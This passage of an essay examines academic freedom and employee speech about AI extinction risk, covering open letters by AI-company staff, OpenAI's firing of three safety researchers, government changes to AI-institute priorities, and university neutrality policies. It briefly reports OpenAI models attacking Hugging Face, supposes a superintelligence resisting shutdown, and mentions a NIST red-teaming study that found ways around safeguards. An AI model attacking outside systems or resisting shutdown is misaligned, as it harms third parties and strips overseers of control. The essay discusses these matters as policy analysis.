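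Some former employees soon used this freedom to criticize OpenAI. In September 2024, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about AI as capable as people. Before May, anyone who had signed the exit agreement would have risked losing their equity by saying that.

### What employees say now

Two years later, far more employees signed a public statement. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies backed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI which automates its own development could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing such development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new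 tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

A copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted online as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. That means 24% signed anonymously, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter. The signatories included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

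This does not mean that employees have become much freer, because the two letters asked for different things. In 2024 the signatories criticised their employers. In 2026 Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, and Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing a letter that their bosses have signed. It is more surprising that 267 people still stayed anonymous, though some may have worried about future employers or strangers online.

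Some of the 70 public comments on the list go further than the statement. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and said that such dynamics make catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies must slow down together if humanity is to survive. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one, where people will "just lose". Mathieu Lariviere, also of Meta, listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of control, and added that he did not speak for the company. All four commented under their own names. Evan Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic when he published his estimate of the risk.

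A letter about military AI is better evidence that employees can oppose their employers. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged the companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The employees were therefore opposing a deal their own companies apparently wanted, though their concerns had more to do with surveillance and weapons than with extinction.

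Neither letter mentions employees who think the fear of extinction is nonsense. These employees had no statement to sign, and those whose chief executive warns of catastrophe may prefer not to dismiss the idea in public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the three say she coined the term "pacing". Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records for that investigation, and Korbak was their technical contact.

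The three gave their accounts on the social network X, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports them along with OpenAI's replies:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | he never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | the way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
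| Wang | she accessed an executive's email | she once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI said that all three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called this a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

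Signing the July letter is unlikely to be the reason for any of the dismissals, since about 330 OpenAI employees signed it, including its chief scientist. OpenAI's explanation could also be true. Most companies would fire someone who passed confidential records to outsiders without permission, whatever the records were about. But talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. To judge his case, an outsider would need to know what he allegedly told METR without permission, and he says OpenAI did not tell even him. Hilton had worried in 2024 about this same accusation, a breach of confidentiality. Outsiders can't easily check it because the evidence is confidential too.

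Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who hear only that somebody mishandled information cannot tell what to avoid, and their safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders. Detailed written reasons would help, at least for the three researchers.

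The dismissed employees worked on severe risks, while the papers at Google were about present harms. An outsider who finds one case suspicious should probably find the other suspicious too, because both companies gave an ordinary reason for their decision and the work could have embarrassed them.

### Instructions from governments

In March 2025 Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had changed its agreement with scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also removed the mention of tools for labelling AI-generated content or tracing where content comes from, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, EMEA Tribune's reprint of the Wired article.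 Smith (2025) writes that NIST had encouraged researchers in the earlier agreement to look for discrimination in models' output, and considers the change short-sighted.

The deletions that Wired reported affected both sides of the dispute. One removed "AI safety", which concerns people who study severe risks, but most of the others concerned present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

The agreement did not forbid anyone from studying fairness. A government may choose what its own institute works on, and a partner who disagreed could do the research elsewhere if someone funded it. The request about ideological bias is more troubling because it comes close to asking for a particular conclusion. A researcher who finds that a model treats Black applicants worse cannot be sure whether the government will accept the finding as evidence of bias in the model or see the finding itself as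 ideologically biased. Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

An executive order in July 2025 bans federal agencies from buying chatbots that show partisan bias, which it defines as including diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism", according to Michigan Public (2025). The order calls these an "existential threat" to reliable AI, but the phrase does not refer to human extinction here. The order applies to companies' products, not to what researchers publish. But it gives companies that want government contracts a reason to avoid research that might lead them to change their models in ways the order forbids.

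According to The Decoder, NIST has never published a completed study in which participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems. They were testing for problems such as disinformation, leaks of personal data and unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots, most of which are present harms. An unpublished report is weak evidence of a restriction by itself, because agencies also shelve reports that are outdated or not good enough.

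Britain made a comparable change in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation. The restriction applied only to present harms, and the institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

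Critics of the extinction debate could fairly cite this as a case of displacement, since a public institute dropped bias as a topic and kept severe risks. This is more direct evidence than a count of laws. However, people who have never worried about extinction also see cyberattacks and weapons as security problems, and Fortune links the change to a general move from regulation towards innovation. Like NIST, the British government changed what its own institute studies, but it did not tell universities what to publish.

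### What protects each speaker

How much someone risks by speaking depends more on their position than on their opinion.

| Speaker | Main protection | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| tenured professor | written charges and a hearing before other scholars | grants and reputation |
| university researcher on a short contract | academic freedom while the contract lasts | the next contract |
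| employee of an AI company | whistleblower law, their contract and any promises in company policy | their job, if the law does not cover what they said |
| former employee | free speech, unless they signed some of it away | lawsuits over confidential information |
| company director | support from other directors | the seat on the board |
| outside partner of a government institute | free speech and the rules of their own employer | the partnership |

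Most OpenAI employees work "at will", which in the United States means the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a dispute over whether its confidentiality agreements required employees to ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied that they did. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the policy lacks detail on specific protections, and employees have to report through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against their complaint. Letting employees report anonymously to an outside body, as the 2024 letter proposed, would avoid that conflict of interest.

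Whistleblower laws give some protection that a company cannot withdraw. But the people who signed the 2024 letter considered ordinary whistleblower laws insufficient, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thinks a legal training run could end in disaster may have no illegal activity to report.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company. The law is more useful to employees who fear extinction than to those who find a biased product, although those employees may be able to use discrimination or consumer law. It is also less useful to someone who, like the researchers OpenAI fired, is in trouble for talking to an outside nonprofit.

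Congress could override state protections of this kind. In a December 2025 letter, a coalition of groups that support whistleblowers warned that a federal measure overriding state AI laws would endanger people inside AI companies (Transparency International U.S., 2025). Podcast host Rob Wiblin says that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York (Wiblin, *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). He doesn't say what it would do to those laws' whistleblower provisions. If his description is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's stated wish to let states go further than federal law.

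Congress could also extend the protection to the whole country by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In a letter that Senator Grassley's office published, supporters argue that the bill would help prevent companies from punishing people who act in the public interest. The bill would make it safer to report a danger, but it would do little for employees who merely disagree with their company about AI risk. An employee who thinks the warnings of extinction are exaggerated has no danger to report, so at a company whose executives issue those warnings, she would have to rely on their tolerance.

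## When does opposition to a research subject infringe academic freedom?

Opposition to a research subject ranges from making a sarcastic remark at a conference to firing a researcher. Universities could not function without some of it, since scholars routinely criticise and reject one another's work. It is hard to say when people who want less talk of extinction, or who want critics of such talk to say less, have gone beyond criticism and are interfering with someone's research.

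### Reasons to discourage a subject

No scholar has a right to attention, a grant or space in a journal. If an agency can fund only ten of a hundred applications, it must reject ninety, and some of those applicants will think the reviewers disliked their subject. A refusal alone therefore does not show that a researcher's academic freedom was infringed.

Academics also have to judge the quality of research, and a subject that attracts poor work will do badly even if the judges are fair. Bareis and colleagues found many weak arguments in the academic literature on existential risk. Someone who has read 81 such papers may reasonably be wary of the next one, but it would be wrong to reject it unread.

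A related objection is that machine learning professors lack some of the relevant expertise. They know how to train a model, but the chance that AI kills everyone also depends on chip factories, virus laboratories, armies and governments. This is a good reason to give less weight to a probability that a famous computer scientist mentions in an interview. But it applies equally to machine learning professors who are sure that nothing will happen. No other discipline has a record of forecasting human extinction either, so allowing only people with proven expertise to discuss the subject would exclude everyone.

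Alarming claims can also do harm. Nature's editors, for example, feared that talk of an AI doomsday would encourage an arms race. But this harm occurs only if people believe the claims, so opponents can reduce it by arguing back. The University of Chicago's *Report of the Committee on Freedom of Expression*, from a committee appointed in 2014, lists the few kinds of speech that a university may restrict, such as threats, harassment and defamation, and frightening the public is not among them. The committee also ruled out suppressing an idea because most people at the university consider it unwise or wrong-headed.

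The best argument for silence concerns details that would help somebody do damage. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines such a hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types, including these:

- a data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen;
- an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details;
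- an attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent that people could already have known.

Researchers can often avoid a data hazard and still publish their main result. A team that gets a drug-design system to propose chemical weapons can report this without listing the molecules. Papers on present harms can also create data hazards, for instance by including the exact prompts that make a chatbot leak personal data.

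Attention hazards are easier to abuse as an excuse, because almost any warning draws attention to something. The concern makes sense for an article that ranks the most promising ways to start a pandemic, but much less for one about loss of control, since a terrorist can do very little with the knowledge that a superintelligence might resist shutdown.

Information hazards also come only from true information, so critics who think the warnings are false can't object to them as information hazards. Bostrom opens his paper by noting the common presumption in favour of knowledge and its spread. If that presumption is right, anyone who wants something withheld should say which detail is dangerous. A funder that asks a biologist to leave out a genetic sequence removes one part of her paper, but a funder that forbids her to mention engineered pandemics ends her research.

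### Reasons to tolerate it

Early warnings often look disreputable. The 1915 declaration on academic freedom, in a passage Reichman quotes, said the university should be an "intellectual experiment station" where new ideas could develop while the public still found them distasteful. An idea at that stage usually has few good papers and few respected supporters. If scholars had to wait for both, no new subject would get started. Most disreputable ideas are wrong, so this is a reason to let some people examine them, not to believe them.

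Judgments of quality can also conceal hostility to a conclusion. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can nearly always find a real fault in the paper, because nearly every paper has one. One way to check for this bias is to ask whether the reviewer would accept the same method if it led to the opposite conclusion. A reviewer who rejects a paper for basing a 10% risk of extinction on researchers' guesses should also reject one that uses similar guesses to call the risk negligible.

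A journal could test its reviewers by sending half of them one version of a paper and the other half a version that differs only in its conclusion. If they accepted one version much more often, they would be judging the conclusion. The same test would work for papers on bias in language models. A single author can't run it because she receives a decision on only one version.

Burgess (2025), in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, argues that self-censorship leads to free riding, because someone who speaks honestly on a difficult topic bears the risk alone while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose 20 people in a department privately worry about extinction. If one of them says so, each of the 20 gains 1 unit from a more open discussion, but the speaker loses 10 units of goodwill. The group as a whole gains 10 units, but the speaker ends up 9 units worse off, so each of them waits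 for somebody else to speak.

Burgess adds that speaking becomes less risky as more people do it, because it seems less of a transgression. Suppose the loss of 10 units is divided among everyone who speaks. If all 20 speak, each loses 0.5 units but gains 1 from their own contribution, so no one has a reason to go quiet again. A joint statement can take a group from silence to this point in one step, and the 2023 statement on extinction was an attempt to do roughly that. The same arithmetic applies to people at an AI safety institute who privately think the fear of extinction is overblown.

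The numbers in this example are invented, but Burgess also cites a 2024 FIRE survey of American academics, in which 35% said they had toned down their writing for fear of controversy. Only 1.6% said their institution had disciplined them for their research, and 2.7% said it had threatened to. Burgess concludes that many academics overestimate the danger. He acknowledges that punishment may instead be rare because people already keep quiet, and suspects that both explanations play a part.

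The danger is also unequal. In Burgess's review of cases from 2023 and 2024, 48 scholars lost a job or a job offer, and only 16 had tenure or were on track to get it. These figures cover controversial subjects in general, so they can't show how many researchers keep quiet about AI. Some self-censorship is also harmless, as when a computer scientist declines to estimate the chance of extinction because she knows nothing about biology.

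In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that silencing an opinion robs the whole human race, and its opponents even more than its supporters. He reasoned that if the opinion is true, its opponents lose a chance to correct their mistake, and if it is false, they lose a clearer understanding of why it is false.

Richards and colleagues argue that an AI system that killed everyone would destroy its own supplies. They can find out how strong this argument is only if someone who disagrees tries hard to refute it. People who fear extinction need capable critics for the same reason. But Mill was writing about the harm of silencing opinions, and a reader who ignores a book about extinction does not cause that harm.

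Most reasons for discouraging research on a subject justify criticising it, rejecting poor papers or leaving out dangerous details, but they don't justify a university or government stopping competent people from studying it. The exception is work that is itself dangerous, such as some experiments with live viruses.

### Chicago and the AAUP on institutional neutrality

A university can also discourage a subject by taking a side. The best-known argument against doing so is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), which a faculty committee under Harry Kalven wrote during the protests against the Vietnam War. The committee called the university "the home and sponsor of critics" and said that it is not itself the critic. The committee argued that a university cannot require its members to agree on a political question, so when it adopts a position it censures everyone who disagrees.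 It should therefore stay neutral and leave its professors and students free to take any side.

The committee allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens its mission and the values of free inquiry. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money, awards honours or joins other organisations. In exceptional cases, it should weigh whether such an activity conflicts with important social values. One member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the provision about social values. He wanted the university to conduct its business honourably but never to use that business to promote moral or political values.

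Universities are still adopting such policies. The trustees of the University of Kentucky approved one in September 2025 and those of the University of Florida in December, according to ACTA's *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality*. (ACTA, the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, campaigns for them.)

The AAUP disagrees with part of this. In *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), its committee on academic freedom concludes that neutrality is neither necessary for academic freedom nor incompatible with it. The committee treats whether an official statement stops people from dissenting as an empirical question. The answer, it says, depends on the subject, the wording and how well the university protects dissenters. It doubts that a university with a good record would stifle climate research by selling its shares in oil companies. It also points out that the Kalven committee itself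 took a collective position from which one member partly dissented.

On AI, the AAUP's view seems right for some people and too optimistic for others. If a university announced that extinction from AI was a global priority, a tenured professor who disagreed could probably ignore it. A junior researcher applying for a job at the university's new AI safety centre might be more careful about disagreeing.

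The Chicago approach relies mainly on individuals to judge ideas and contest the ones they oppose, while the AAUP gives more weight to the judgment of disciplines. The AAUP would let a department make a public statement on a matter within its expertise, arguing that a ban would deprive society of the collective voice of experts. It recognises that dissenters may feel more pressure in a department than in a whole university, so it suggests anonymous votes. According to an opinion article in Inside Higher Ed, the Kalven principles restrict only senior administrators and leave everyone else free to speak.

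Extinction from AI is a hard case for departmental statements because no single department has the expertise. Computer scientists might vote that the risk is serious and sociologists that it is a distraction, and each group could claim to speak about its own subject. An open letter from individual professors would give the public much the same information. It would also show how many people agree, without pressuring doctoral students whose supervisors would be counting the votes in a department.

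Both approaches discourage a university from condemning its own scholars. The AAUP considers such condemnation far more likely to frighten people than a general statement, and would leave criticism of controversial work to others in the field. A dispute at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in September 2026 shows that a university can provoke protest merely by distancing itself from an event. After a law school symposium on the consequences of the September 11 attacks, Chancellor Julio Frenk said that UCLA rejected antisemitism and terrorism and did not endorse the event. According to the Los Angeles Times article *UCLA chancellor faces faculty outcry over 9/11 statement*, 52 members of the law faculty signed a letter demanding a retraction. Frenk replied that he had not condemned anything and that the event had gone ahead unchanged.

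Frenk is right that nobody lost the chance to speak. But universities don't endorse most of the events they host, so a leader who says the university doesn't endorse one particular event singles it out. Tim Groeling, the chair of UCLA's Academic Senate, objected to administrators "selectively commenting on faculty activities". A president who distanced the university from a conference on extinction, or from one on racist algorithms, would invite the same complaint. Using a standard disclaimer for every event would avoid it.

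### May a university sign a statement or lobby on a bill?

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the US Senate that Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute also signed (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding government safety standards.

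Under the Chicago approach, a university should not sign a letter like this, though any of its professors may. Under the AAUP's approach, it may sign if it decides jointly with its faculty and protects those who disagree. The Chicago approach seems better here. A university's own scholars are still investigating whether AI could cause extinction, and an official answer could make some of them look disloyal. Senators would also learn more from the signatures of 200 professors than from a president's alone. For the same reasons, a university should not sign a declaration that the fear of extinction is hype.

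Lobbying is more complicated, because some AI bills affect universities directly. The CREATE AI Act would set up a national resource that gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Florida's neutrality policy covers only issues "not directly related to its mission, governance, or operations", so the university could support this bill without violating the policy.

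Bernie Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence is a less clear case. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If the ban prevented university laboratories from doing legitimate research, the Kalven exception for threats to a university's mission could apply. The university could then object to the restriction on its research, but its professors would still be the ones to address whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

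Universities can also end up in a lobbying campaign without deciding to. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the state's legislators that the bill was "unworkable", and said it was writing on behalf of the open-source AI community, including "academic experts". In November it began running advertisements against the bill. Field (2025) reports in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the advertisements probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The AI Alliance's members include Meta and IBM as well as Cornell, Dartmouth, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked several member universities whether they had known about the campaign, and none answered before the article appeared.

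There is no evidence that these universities approved the advertisements. They could argue that the bill affected their research, since the AI Alliance claimed it would discourage AI research and collaborations. But the New York State Senate described the bill as applying only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Any effect on universities would have been indirect, for instance if a company stopped releasing open models that academics use. That concern is legitimate but a weak reason to lend a university's name to advertisements about jobs.

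A Cornell professor who supports the RAISE Act can still say so. But her employer belongs to an organisation that campaigned against it, possibly without anyone at Cornell discussing the matter. The Kalven committee said that a university unavoidably acts as an institution when it joins other organisations. Universities could ask such organisations to exclude them from lobbying, and leave if the organisations refuse. They should do the same with an organisation that lobbies for stricter laws to prevent extinction.

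### Four questions for judging a case

Four questions help to distinguish an infringement from ordinary criticism.

| Question | Closer to ordinary criticism | Closer to an infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | a colleague, a newspaper | an employer, a government, a funder that dominates the field |
| What does the researcher lose? | an argument, an invitation | a job, permission to publish |
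| Is the ground quality or conclusion? | faults that would also sink a paper with the opposite conclusion | the conclusion, or the embarrassment it causes |
| Do other outlets remain? | many journals and funders | few or none |

The answers don't add up to a score. A colleague without any power may object to a conclusion as loudly as he likes. A university that dismisses a competent scholar because of her conclusion infringes her academic freedom. If another university hires her the next day, that reduces the damage but doesn't excuse the dismissal. Reichman recounts that in 1210 a church council banned the teaching of Aristotle's books on natural philosophy in Paris, and that about twenty years later the University of Toulouse invited scholars to come and hear them taught there. The invitation didn't help anyone who had to stay in Paris.

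Nature's editorial against talk of an AI doomsday infringed nobody's academic freedom. The editors objected to the effects of discussing a subject rather than to the quality of particular papers, but no researcher lost a job or a grant, and researchers could still submit to other journals. It would have been more worrying if the editors had started to reject good papers for their conclusions about extinction.

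The pressure that Cremer and Kemp reported infringed academic freedom if someone with power over their jobs or funding tried to stop their paper because of its conclusions. The public evidence doesn't establish that anyone did, since they described colleagues who feared for their funding, and the paper was published. A threat to funding would have been serious because their field had few other donors.

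Gebru suffered the largest loss, her job at Google, though she and the company disagree about whether she resigned. Academic freedom did not cover her because Google is not a university. A university that told a professor to withdraw a paper would need to show other scholars that the paper was bad. Google's requests for a positive tone in other papers suggest that quality was not its only concern.

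The US instruction on research language came from a government, but researchers who refused to follow it risked only a partnership and could still publish elsewhere. The request to reduce "ideological bias" is closer to an infringement than the removal of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from a list of skills, because it could affect findings as well as topics.

Swapping the research subjects can reveal favouritism in how these questions are applied. If Nature had instead told its readers to stop talking about biased algorithms, or Google had asked for the withdrawal of a paper on human extinction from AI, the answers should be the same.

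### Calling the subject nonsense

A professor who calls existential risk nonsense is using the same freedom as one who warns of it. The University of Chicago's 2014 committee wrote that members of the university may criticise and contest any view expressed on campus, but may not obstruct others from expressing it. By the four questions, an insult from a colleague is ordinary criticism, even if it is unfair and the colleague has never read a paper on the subject. If hundreds of colleagues say the same thing, a student may well choose another topic. That can be a loss to research, but a university could prevent it only by punishing people for their opinions.

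The professor's position changes when she sits on a hiring committee, because there she is using the university's power. She may still vote against an applicant who works on extinction risk if the applicant's papers are poor. But her colleagues can ask whether she has read the papers, and whether she would hold an applicant who works on bias to the same standard.

Burgess suggests that hiring and promotion committees could penalise academics who have taken part in attempts to censor other scholars' work, though not those who merely criticise it in public. Such a penalty is reasonable for someone who abused a position, such as a reviewer who rejected a paper because she disliked its conclusion. It goes too far for someone who only signed a petition asking a journal to retract a paper on extinction, because she was expressing an opinion that the editors were free to ignore. If the editors retract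 a sound paper because of its conclusion, they are responsible for infringing academic freedom.
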